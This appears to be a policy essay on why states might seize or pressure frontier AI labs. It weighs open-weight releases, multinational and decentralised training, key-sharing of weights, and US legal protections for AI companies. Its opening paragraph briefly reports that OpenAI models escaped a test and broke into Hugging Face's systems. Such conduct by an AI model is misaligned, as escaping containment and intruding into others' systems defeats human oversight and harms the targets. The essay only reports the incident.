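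Open models help defenders too. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The Next Web quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster. A hospital cannot change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Papadatos has the better argument about institutions that update their software slowly, including many that people depend on most.

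These tests cover only hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from them. If an open model could give serious help with biological weapons, the case against release would be much stronger, because defenders can't patch against a disease as they can against a software flaw. Supporters of the insurance argument therefore need to make it model by model. The cyber evidence does not rule out releasing models like Kimi K3, but the risk from release will rise as open models approach Mythos's abilities.

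Nick Bostrom identified another drawback in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term and thought it could make it harder for a small group to monopolise advanced AI. But he argued that sharing code and science also brings rivals closer together, and a leader with little or no lead risks falling behind if it adopts safety measures that slow it down or make its AI less capable. He was more confident that openness about safety techniques and goals would be beneficial. Bostrom was writing before anyone could download a model like Kimi K3, and publishing weights reveals less than publishing the methods used to train them. But rivals can study and adapt published weights, so his concern still applies in part.

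### Seizing before the release

A state may respond to a planned release by seizing the company first. In the example, suppose the state also values keeping the technology from others at 40. If it seizes the company before the release, it gets 40 from using the technology and 40 from denying it to others, for a total of 80. If it waits, it gets a free model worth 60, but so does everyone else. The expected release therefore makes it worthwhile to seize the company beforehand, although the state would have no reason to do so afterwards.

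The state might have left the same company alone if it had planned to keep its weights private. A company with good security already denies the technology to others, so the state gets that 40 without seizing anything. In the earlier example, pressure on the company was worth another 43, for a total of 83, slightly more than the 80 from seizure. If the chance of release is p, the value of waiting falls to

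83 − 23p

because a release reduces it from 83 to 60. Seizure pays as soon as p is greater than 3 ÷ 23, or about 13 percent. With other numbers the threshold would be different, but even a fairly small chance of release can matter to a state that was already close to seizing.

Instead of seizing a company to stop a release, a government could often forbid the release and leave the company in private hands. This would still keep the weights from spreading, and the state would not lose the company's researchers. China's draft rules work this way, and the US Navy did something similar without a formal order in 1919, when it persuaded General Electric not to sell its transmitters to British Marconi. A planned release is therefore more likely to lead a government to classify the model than to seize the company. Seizure becomes more tempting if officials doubt that a ban would hold, because an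 employee can publish weights much faster than a court can act.

There is little evidence yet that governments will go this far over AI. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by the 27th, which gave Beijing 11 days to intervene. It let the release go ahead, even though Reuters reported that month that officials were discussing restrictions on advanced models. But Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier, and a state might be much more likely to intervene if a company planned to publish the best model in the world.

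### Releasing everything, waiting, or releasing older models

A company could release each model after a fixed delay, or only once newer models had made it clearly outdated, instead of publishing its newest model immediately or never publishing anything. The table compares releasing models at launch, after six months and after a year, using the same example and rate of ageing.

| | At launch | After six months | After a year |
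|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the free model to the state | Highest | 50 | 25 |
| Does seizure, worth 40, still pay? | No | No | Yes |
| Time for defenders to prepare | None | Six months | A year |
| State's reason to act before release | Strongest | Weaker, with a known deadline | Weakest |

Releasing the weights at launch gives users the best protection if the company manages to do it. It is also the most dangerous choice and the one most likely to make the government intervene before the release. The company would also struggle to fund its next model, since customers could run the current one without paying the company. Ball and Lambert both supported open models but expected a world in which all models were free commodities to go badly.

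A six-month delay looks like the best compromise in the example. It deters seizure once releases are under way and gives defenders with access to the closed model time to find and fix flaws. AISI calls the present lag between closed and open models "preparation time" for this reason. But that time helps only if people install the fixes, and the Firefox result suggests that attackers can use the fixes to find the flaws. With a regular schedule, the government also knows how long it has to stop each release.

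Older models are the safest to publish because other developers have usually caught up with them, so they add little to what criminals can already get. Publishing a new but weaker model has much the same effect. In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and released GPT-5 as a closed model. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scored about 141 and GPT-5 scored 150. Models like gpt-oss-120b would keep many ordinary services running if a government withdrew the best ones, but they would do little to deter a state that wanted to seize frontier models.

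However long the delay, the company must also decide what to do if a model still looks dangerous when its release date arrives. If it leaves itself free to postpone the release, a government can press it to keep postponing. If it binds itself to publish, it may have to release a model that it knows people will use to cause serious harm.

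## Whether seizure risk favours spreading development across companies and countries

A company that keeps its weights private is a less tempting target for state seizure if other organisations are also developing frontier models. People who recommend distributed development often don't distinguish between having several labs in one country, having data centres or projects in several countries, and training over the internet on many small sites. These need separate treatment because a government has much more power over some of them than others.

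### Several companies in one country

A government that can buy from several labs has less reason to seize one. In the running example, seizure costs the state 10 and preserves half of the technology's value V, and buying access gives it a fraction b of V. Suppose competition leads labs to offer lower prices and looser terms, which raises b from 0.3 to 0.45.

| | V = 100 | V = 300 |
|---|---|---|
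| Seize | 40 | 140 |
| Buy from one dominant lab (b = 0.3) | 30 | 90 |
| Buy from competing labs (b = 0.45) | 45 | 135 |

When V is 100, the state now does better by buying. When V is 300, it still does better by seizing, but only by 5 instead of 50. The value of V above which seizing is better than buying rises from 50 to 200.

Competition probably also reduces how much of a lab survives seizure, because unhappy researchers can move to a rival without leaving the city. If the surviving share fell from 0.5 to 0.4, it would be less than b, and seizure would not be worthwhile at any value of V. A state that wants to deny the technology to others also gains little by seizing one lab while the lab's rivals sell something similar.

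But competition protects the industry better than it protects a lab that refuses the government's terms. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI. Bostrom expects that, in general, if one company declines to build a product it thinks would harm society, another may build it for the profit. So even if competition prevents a seizure, the government may still be able to use AI in the ways that made people fear one.

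It also works only while the labs are close in capability. If one lab pulls far ahead, the state can't buy an equivalent elsewhere, so b falls just when the leading model is most valuable. A lab whose AI speeds up its own research could open such a gap quickly.

Close competition also leaves a leading lab less room to pause for safety. Bostrom does not say whether one company or many would be better, because the answer depends on whether AGI is much like earlier technologies or carries a serious risk of a superintelligence that nobody can control. People most worried about that risk might reasonably accept a higher chance of seizure in return for a slower race.

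One law can apply to every lab in the country. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading American developers have let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. An executive order in June 2026 created a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release. Applying such rules to ten labs takes the government little more effort than applying them to two. Competition among American labs therefore gives the US government less reason to appropriate one of them, but does little to hinder classification.

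### Data centres abroad

Bostrom proposes that an AGI company spread its data centres across several countries, as far as security allows, and keep some intellectual property, including model weights, abroad. If the US government knew it could not capture these assets, it might be less likely to try to seize the company.

In the example, suppose that 30 percent of what the state would otherwise get depends on data centres abroad. The surviving share then falls from 0.5 to 0.35. With b at 0.3 and V at 100, seizure yields 25, less than the 30 from buying access. If V is 300, seizure yields 95, slightly more than the 90 from buying.

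Placing sites abroad can protect computing power from seizure, but not weights. As long as the company keeps one copy of the weights at home, its government can take that copy and run the model. The foreign sites would still let the rest of the company carry on, so customers might keep their service.

A host country can also seize the data centres on its territory. Bostrom counts this as an advantage, because a host could do so as a last resort if the United States broke its promises to foreign investors. But a host could also seize them for its own reasons. A company cannot move a data centre after building it, so it would be exposed in the same way as the foreign oil companies. A lab that placed its data centres in a country with weaker courts instead of the United States might even increase its risk of seizure.

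Dependence on American chips makes seizure less attractive to a host country. In the agreement Woodward and Rogoyski describe between the United Arab Emirates and the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus, the Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. The chips and much of the expertise are still American, so if the Emirates seized the campus, they might not be able to replace the chips as they aged. The same dependence also gives the US government some power over the campus. According to an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, national data centres built to avoid relying on American cloud companies mostly depend on other American technology instead.

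The US government could also stop a lab from moving its assets abroad. Redwood Research argues that a president could block the export of chips and weights under existing law, and this argument applies to part of a company as well as to the whole. A lab would have to build its foreign sites before officials objected, but officials who saw it doing so might act early.

Bostrom also suggests a technical safeguard for data centres that stay in America. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to stop sending to shut the data centres down. They could do this if the United States seized the company or its foreign investors' shares.

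The threat would be credible only if the government could not bypass the switch after taking over the building. The United States would also have to let foreign countries install a device that could turn off its leading AI. A government willing to agree to this would probably have little intention of seizing the company, although the switch might still restrain a later president.

### What American allies wanted after losing access

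Foreign governments became much more interested in these ideas when the June 2026 export order cut off access to Fable and Mythos. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) reports that the order revived European calls for "sovereign AI", meaning national control over models, computing infrastructure and data. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

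In the short term, though, the allies mostly asked for their access back. The leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, met in France from 15 to 17 June and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced American models. The partners could be countries or companies, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Macron expected progress within weeks, Stargardter reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026). The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close coordination with Washington but added that Europe needed to catch up.

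A trusted partners scheme gives allies access without spreading development. The American government would still decide whom to trust and could change its mind. Woodward and Rogoyski think allies will therefore want alternatives, as they did with satellite navigation. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance, because the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis. But a European lab would need a much longer and less predictable commitment of money than Galileo did, because a frontier model can be out of date within months, while a navigation system stays useful for many years.

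Woodward and Rogoyski consider frontier training out of reach for countries that start with little AI capability. Such countries could instead run open or licensed models on domestic hardware for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. This would keep essential services going after a cut-off, but would not produce the next model. Canada has chosen a mix of domestic capacity, targeted laws and coalitions on particular issues, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* similarly argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep some freedom of choice.

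### A shared project

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI governance initiative, is the most detailed plan for doing this together. It proposes that "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI research that cannot sustain a frontier lab alone, pool computing power, researchers and specialised data to train models that all of them could use. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users in a country, but the large cost of training it is fixed, so sharing the training cost makes economic sense.

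The plan calls for a few core facilities, fewer than there are member countries, because researchers need to work together in large enough groups. Other sites would contribute computing power. Members would oversee the project but let its managers make quick decisions. A member's rights to use the models could depend on what it contributed.

The rest of the G7 is severely short of computing power compared with the United States. In the October 2025 data that Abecassis and colleagues use, the United States had 1,079,000 H100-equivalents, a measure based on a common Nvidia AI chip, while the other G7 countries together had 79,000. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Together they would have roughly as many chips as one American site, Colossus 2, which Woodward and Rogoyski estimate has about 550,000.

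Costs are also rising quickly. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. These projections extrapolate from past trends and may be too low. For 2026 they put the most expensive run at about $1.1 billion, whereas Anthropic's chief executive had expected runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by then.

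Abecassis and colleagues hope to make up part of the difference with better methods and talent. They find that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. But this includes people who left for American labs and may not want to return. Citations also reflect past publications more than current frontier work, much of which companies keep secret.

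The project is most vulnerable to seizure at its core facilities. Whoever hosts the main facility could take the weights, many of the researchers and much of the computing power. Spreading the researchers more widely would reduce this risk but make the project less likely to reach the frontier.

A host government would have more reason to hesitate before seizing a joint project than a purely domestic lab, because it would be taking something from its partners. Abecassis and colleagues argue that having members with different interests would also make it harder to withhold a model from everyone else. This seems right for disputes among members, but the United States could still withhold chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the plan assumes continued access to American hardware, so the project would be safest from US interference if it stayed on good terms with the US government.

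Bostrom has further doubts about international projects. Staff from many countries, perhaps with diplomatic protection, would make secrets hard to keep. Such a project might also be slow to set up, and it would not stop companies or other governments from competing with it.

In *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, Frazier (2025) objects more broadly to countries building their own AI. National security gives governments a reason to direct the work through approved institutions, and the huge cost of building AI favours companies that depend on the state. Military uses then take money and talent from medicine, education and other public purposes, and each country's efforts encourage other countries to do the same.

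If Frazier is right, a world with more national labs could have more state control of AI but fewer seizures, since governments would control many of the labs from the start. A shared project would avoid some of the rivalry between its members, but governments would still control it. Frazier would prefer agreements under which countries share AI technology unless they can justify withholding it. The June order made such agreements more valuable to allies but harder for them to trust.

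### Training over the internet

Many small sites, perhaps with different owners in different countries, could also train one model together. Large companies already combine several of their own data centres for a single run, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a possible ten-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Splitting a run this way can help a company find enough electricity, but a government can still give orders to that one owner. It would be much harder for a government to control training by independent participants over the public internet.

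It is also much harder to do. In ordinary training, thousands of chips work in step and exchange their results after every small update to the model. They need very fast connections, and a single slow or broken chip can hold up the rest. According to *Agora* (2026), Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 405B, about one every three hours.

Home internet connections are far too slow for this method. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters over typical connections would take about 5,000 years, with eight days of communication for each update.

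The main solution is to communicate less often and send less each time. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, combined both approaches:

1. Each participant starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone for 30 steps on its own share of the data.
2. It calculates how far each weight has changed, and selects the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096.
3. It sends each selected change as a rough two-bit value, with 12 bits to identify its position. It saves most of what it left out and adds this to the next round's changes.
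4. All participants average the changes they receive and update their copies, so that everyone has the same model again.

Sending a full block at 32 bits per value would take 131,072 bits. The compressed block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits, about 146 times fewer. Participants also communicate only once every 30 steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of nearly 4,400.

Compression and infrequent updates reduce quality somewhat, and the loss grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI reports that going from one participant to eight is like losing a third of the computing power. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computing power as a central site to get the same result.

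The table gives estimates of the computation used in three large training runs conducted over the internet. Each estimate, in operations, is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience, first run | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ |
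| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ |

In March 2026, Covenant-72B was the largest model trained across computers linked by the internet. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6 percent of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a conventionally trained model from 2023. But Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4, had used about 1,000 times as much computation as the largest training runs over the internet. Covenant-72B did not noticeably narrow that gap.

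Training runs conducted over the internet had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculated that internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. It doubted that this would happen, because independent developers would struggle to gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have supported a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, comparable to those of GPT-4's generation. A network as well funded as Bitcoin could support much larger runs, but nobody has built one for AI.

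Existing runs are also vulnerable to government interference. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are expensive data centre hardware. Participants exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company, and a validator decided whose updates to use. A US order to Cloudflare could have interrupted the run, at least until participants found other storage.

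If such networks reached the frontier, no single government could easily stop a training run, even to enforce a safety rule. Epoch AI notes that many proposals for regulating AI assume frontier training happens in large data centres that governments can find. Training over the internet would weaken such rules whether or not seizure was likely.

### Full copies or shares

Whether more sites make weights safer depends on what each site holds. Every participant in training Covenant-72B had a full copy of the weights. Its developers published the model, so they didn't need to keep the weights secret, but a lab that wanted to keep its weights private would have to be more careful about what each site held.

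Suppose a lab has sites in three countries, and each host has a 10 percent chance of seizing its site, independently of the others. If each site has a full copy, the chance that at least one government gets the weights is

1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 percent

which is nearly three times the risk with a single site.

The lab could instead encrypt the weights and divide the key into three shares, so that a government needs more than one share to unlock them. If any two shares are enough, the chance that governments seize enough of them is

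3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent

If using the model requires all three shares, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of being seized, the chance that all three are seized is 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. Different governments would also have to combine the shares they had seized, so the chance that any of them could use the model is lower still. A government that knows one share is useless on its own also has less reason to seize it.

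But the lab needs the shares too. If a government keeps any share it seizes and the lab has no backup, dividing the key more strictly makes the lab more likely to lose its own model.

| What the three sites hold | Governments can get the weights | The lab loses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Shares, any two needed | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Shares, all three needed | 0.1% | 27.1% |

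Fires and technical failures add to the risk of loss. Requiring all three shares also gives each host a veto, which it could use to halt the lab during an unrelated dispute over trade or defence, even if it did not want the model.

The least realistic assumption is that seizures are independent. Several governments might react to the same crisis, and the United States might press its allies to act together. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a crisis, and each host has a 55 percent chance of seizing its site in a crisis and a 5 percent chance otherwise. Each site still faces an overall risk of 10 percent, but the chance that governments seize all three rises from 0.1 to 1.7 percent, and the chance of at least two seizures rises from 2.8 to 6.4 percent. If all three sites are in one country and a single order covers them, dividing the key among them leaves the risk at 10 percent, however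 many shares are needed.

Sharing a key does not protect the weights while a lab is running the model in the ordinary way. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) presents a way for several participants to train and run a model without assembling its full weights. A government that seized one site would get only part of the model, even while the model was running. But a public run of this general kind reached only 7.5 billion parameters. A frontier model would also probably be slower if run this way, because every answer would have to pass through several sites.

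For a lab that must keep its weights private, requiring two of three shares is the most practical choice. The lab can carry on if one host refuses to cooperate, provided it trusts the other two not to take the model together.

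## Whether seizure risk favours stronger legal protection for AI companies

Dividing a key among three countries protects a lab's weights only if the host governments show restraint. Legal protection, which American companies already have to some degree, depends even more on that restraint.

### Seizure without an act of Congress

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills because steelworkers were about to strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. A president needs authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress to seize property, and Truman had neither. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents this power and decided against it.

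Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved an action and weakest when Congress opposes it. If Congress has been silent, that power depends on the circumstances. A president who sent troops into a lab's data centres without a statute authorising it would probably lose in court.

But *Youngstown* does not restrict Congress. In 1952, two laws let a president take property for defence, although the government admitted it had not met their conditions. One was a provision of the original Defense Production Act. Congress let that provision lapse in 1953 but could restore it. The other, in the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in force and lets a president take a plant, for fair payment, if its owner refuses to fill certain military orders. Lawyers could dispute whether the law covers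 a data centre or a model, but a president who wanted to seize a lab might try it first.

*Youngstown* also protects companies less against measures milder than seizure, because the government can usually find a statute to support them. A federal judge temporarily blocked Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk early in the dispute, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. But the D.C. Circuit rejected the company's challenge to its exclusion under a second supply chain law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

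### Paying for what the state takes

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, but does not forbid the taking. If Congress has authorised it and the government pays, the owner cannot refuse to sell.

The rule probably covers a lab's weights and unpublished methods. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto challenged a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency use one company's pesticide data to assess a rival's product, and publish some of the data. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the right to keep others out is central to them. This weakens the argument that a government takes nothing if it copies the weights and leaves the lab with its own copy.

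Monsanto still got less than it wanted. The Court thought the agency might owe money only for data Monsanto submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality. After 1978, Monsanto knew the agency could reuse its data but submitted it anyway to sell its products. The Court also refused to stop the agency from using the data, since Monsanto could sue for payment afterwards. So if a future safety law let the government reuse any weights it inspected, a lab that submitted its weights might have no claim to compensation.

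Compensation depends on what the owner loses, which may be much less than the government gains. In a 1949 case about a tugboat the government had taken during the Second World War, the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay for a rise in price caused by its own wartime need. A lab could likewise become far more valuable to the government in a crisis without becoming much more expensive to take.

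The government may not owe compensation for some measures. In 1942 it closed most of the country's gold mines to free workers for the war effort, and the Supreme Court later held that this was not a taking because the government had not taken possession of the mines. A ban on releasing or exporting a model is similar. The Court also denied compensation for oil depots in Manila that the US Army had destroyed in 1941 to keep them from the Japanese. A government that deleted a lab's weights to keep them from an enemy might make the same argument.

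### Bostrom's ownership model

Bostrom wants to give powerful people a personal reason to oppose seizure. Under his "open global investment" model, one or more companies develop AGI, and people and governments around the world can buy shares in them. The host government regulates the companies but promises not to take them over. Bostrom thinks the present system roughly resembles this, so he is partly advising against moving away from it.

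Bostrom considers foreign owners a safeguard. In his example of a single American company, even rival governments and their citizens could invest, up to perhaps 20 percent per country. By contrast, RCA's founding rules in 1919 capped all foreigners together at 20 percent of the voting stock because the Navy considered foreign owners a danger.

The company could issue shares with different voting power. In Bostrom's illustration, class A shares carry one vote, class B ten and class C 1,000. Anyone could buy class A, while the other classes might go only to citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI. Founders could receive some of the class C shares. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely spread, but this structure could concentrate the votes. If founders held 1 percent of all shares as class C and the public held the rest as class A, the founders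 would have 1,000 votes for every 99 held by the public, or about 91 percent of the total.

Bostrom would also like charities that aim to benefit humanity to own a significant part of the company. Its board would meet more often than most and have more resources for internal oversight.

In return, government leaders would promise not to nationalize the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell, and would repeat these promises from time to time. Bostrom would prefer to put the promises in laws and treaties, but thinks informal pledges are better than nothing. The company could also borrow methods from oil and mining firms in unstable countries, such as putting intellectual property in overseas holding companies. This would add to the protection provided by the foreign data centres he proposes.

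The shareholders are meant to ensure that these promises are kept. If politicians and wealthy families own part of the company, a president who seizes it takes their money and weakens the property rights that protect everything else they own. Multinational companies that build expensive infrastructure in countries with weak courts likewise bring in prominent local families as co-investors. Bostrom also hopes that rival countries would be less inclined to race against or sabotage a company they partly owned.

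Chile's copper nationalization gives this idea limited support. Kennecott, which had allies in Chile, did better than Anaconda, which had none. President Salvador Allende's government paid Anaconda nothing for its mines. The military government that replaced it agreed in 1974 to pay the company about $250 million. Kennecott's allies helped it get paid, but they didn't prevent the seizure of its mines.

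The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast found a more encouraging example in England after the revolution of 1688. Kings could no longer raise taxes without the consent of Parliament, which represented many of the wealthy people who lent money to the government. Lenders became willing to lend far more. But Parliament had a formal veto over the king, whereas a lab's shareholders could only influence a president.

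An AI company might also have too little political support for Bostrom's model to work. He notes that, unlike a defence contractor, it would employ few people for its size, and the public might blame it for mass unemployment while it made enormous profits. He suggests that pension funds and governments hold some of the shares, so that fewer people feel left out, and that the company provide some free tools or education.

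Wide ownership may not produce many independent defenders either. According to Bostrom's figures, the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about a quarter of the votes in America's largest listed companies. A president who wanted shareholders to stay quiet could start by pressing those three firms, which the government regulates.

### Investment treaties

Existing investment treaties show what Bostrom's treaties might do, though he does not specify what his would contain. Many existing treaties let a foreign investor take a government to international arbitration instead of relying on that government's courts. An American founder could not use one against the United States, and neither could many foreign shareholders, because the United States has bilateral investment treaties with only about 40 countries, not including Britain, Germany or Japan.

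The American model treaty also lets a government take measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security. A government that seized a lab would almost certainly cite essential security as its reason.

Even an investor who wins may have trouble collecting. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay $50 billion to the former majority shareholders of the oil company Yukos, and Russia was still refusing more than ten years later.

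One advantage of treaties over ordinary laws is that, under the American model treaty, existing investments keep their protection for ten years after a country ends the treaty. Congress could pass a law overriding the treaty in American courts, but the United States would still be breaking its international obligations.

### Public benefit charters and trusts

A public benefit charter mainly protects a company's mission from its shareholders. Under Delaware law, the directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a public purpose named in its charter. Anthropic took this form and added a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and could eventually choose most of its board.

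These arrangements can help directors who turn down a profitable military contract, because shareholders have less ground to complain. But they don't give the company a right to refuse a lawful government order. A trust could even make it easier for a government to gain control, since the government could influence the board by winning over a few trustees, without buying shares.

Bostrom suggests that foreign governments could sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its mission. Delaware allows only shareholders with a large enough stake to bring such a suit, so these governments would have to invest first. They would be suing the company and its directors, not a government that had seized it.

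| Protection | Against the state | Against shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| *Youngstown* | Blocks a president who acts without legal authority | None |
| Fifth Amendment | Requires payment for a taking | None |
| Investment treaty | May require payment to foreign investors | None |
| Influential shareholders | Raise the political cost | None, and they may gain power over the company |
| Public benefit charter | Almost none | Lets directors put the mission ahead of some profit |
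| Independent trust | Almost none | Limits shareholders' choice of directors |

### Bills against retaliation

None of these protections deals directly with a government that punishes a supplier for setting conditions. In March 2026 Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, proposed an amendment to the Defense Production Act that would have stopped agencies from retaliating against suppliers of high-risk technology who limited its use in order to protect Americans. He objected to using either supply chain labels or orders under the Act as punishment (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Silicon Valley Legislator Previews Congressional Action in Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute*, 2026).

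A House committee rejected the amendment by 25 votes to 16. Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026) reports that support split along party lines. Warren Davidson, a Republican, said Congress had not yet worked out its approach to AI. The committee's Republican chairman, French Hill, thought the Act should be about managing scarcity and was wary of undercutting government authority. He added that someone may always object to how the military uses what it buys, and that such objections do not make the government's decisions retaliation.

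Hill's last point is the main difficulty in drafting such a law, because agencies must remain free to choose their suppliers. A narrower rule could let an agency stop buying from a company but forbid it to make other businesses cut ties with that company. This rule would have covered Hegseth's broadest threat against Anthropic without requiring the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

Other bills address related problems. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, includes an AI Guardrails Act that would limit how the Defense Department uses AI. If Congress set those limits, suppliers would have less need to put them in contracts. The Preventing AI Censorship Act would let citizens sue if federal officials coerced an AI provider into restricting its model in ways that violated free speech. It would not have helped Anthropic, which was under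 pressure to remove restrictions. Neither bill had moved past introduction by early August.

Congress could also limit government shareholding. Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*, described a Senate defence panel's plan for safeguards on the Pentagon's direct equity investments, with an oversight board and required briefings. These provisions concerned the Pentagon, so they might not stop another department from taking a stake in a lab.

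### Promises the government can break

A legal promise not to seize a company is weak because the government that makes it can usually repeal it. One Congress cannot stop the next from changing an ordinary law. The temptation to break the promise is strongest in an emergency, when the technology may seem essential and opponents of seizure may look unpatriotic. Guriev and colleagues found the same problem with promises about oil taxes.

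To see how far a reliable promise could help, suppose legal protection raises the cost of seizure, c, from 10 to 25 in the running example, with the other numbers unchanged.

| | V = 100 | V = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Seize, with c at 10 | 40 | 140 |
| Seize, with c at 25 | 25 | 125 |
| Buy access | 30 | 90 |

The protection stops seizure when the technology is worth 100 to the state, because buying access now yields more. It fails at 300, where seizure still yields 125 and buying access yields 90. The value above which the state gains more by seizing than by buying access has risen from 50 to 125. To prevent seizure at 300, c would have to be at least 60.

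A cost that grew with the technology's value would deter seizure better. If the state had to pay the owners a fifth of V on top of the original cost of 10, seizure would yield 0.3V − 10, which is always less than the 0.3V from buying access. Full compensation could easily be that high, since labs are so valuable. Liccardo described Anthropic as a $380 billion company in March. But a court would not normally make the government pay more because its own need had suddenly grown. If V jumped from 100 to 300 in a crisis while compensation stayed at 20, seizure would yield 120, compared with 90 from buying access.

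These figures also depend on the government keeping its promise. Suppose it can repeal the extra protection with a political penalty of only 4. When V is 100, seizure yields 50 − 10 − 4 = 36, so it again beats buying access. The protection deters seizure only if the penalty for repealing it is at least 10.

The United States has broken an explicit financial promise in an emergency. Some government bonds promised payment in gold of a fixed value, but Congress cancelled such promises in 1933, during the Depression. In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court held that Congress had no power to cancel the promise in the government's own bonds. It still awarded the bondholder nothing, because he had not shown any loss of buying power.

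A contract may at least secure some compensation. In the 1980s, regulators promised favourable accounting rules to savings banks that took over failing ones, but Congress abolished those rules in 1989. Three of the banks later sued, two of which regulators had seized for no longer having enough capital. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its contracts, but the ruling did not restore the seized banks.

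Some critics of Bostrom's model doubt that the United States can credibly promise foreign investors anything under President Trump. Bostrom replied that demand for American assets remained strong and that interest rates on 30-year government bonds were not especially high by historical standards. He thinks promises based on American property law may therefore be more reliable than other government commitments. This is reasonable for ordinary investments, but bond prices are weak evidence of how a government would treat a company it considered decisive for national security.

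Protection can still help if it leads the government to choose a milder measure. In the earlier example, with V at 300, pressure on a lab yielded 133, slightly less than the 140 from seizure. With c at 25, seizure yields only 125, so the state would choose pressure. The lab would keep its owners and probably more of its staff. But it would still face export orders and threats to its contracts, and the payment rule does little to prevent these.

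### Regulating a company without taking it over

The better this protection works, the more power it may leave with the company's owners. Sanders's proposed tax, payable in stock, would violate Bostrom's pledges even if voters supported it. Someone who thinks the public should own half of the industry would reasonably see those pledges as a way to put private wealth beyond democratic control.

Bostrom answers that a government can give up the option of seizing a company and still regulate it. Under his model, the government could block an unsafe product or even stop the company from developing more advanced models until it met safety standards. It could also tax the company under general rules. This answers much of the safety objection, but not the claim that the public deserves a larger share of ownership.

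Amodei, whose company had been in conflict with the government for much of the year, proposed strong regulation of this kind in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside labs, and government authority to block risky training. Under his proposal, labs would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. None of this would require the government to own a lab or use its models.

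Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The FRONTIER Act in the House would similarly let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Steptoe's summary, a provisional order would last 45 days, and a final order, which would require a written finding, would last 90 days. The largest developers would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess their work at least every six months.

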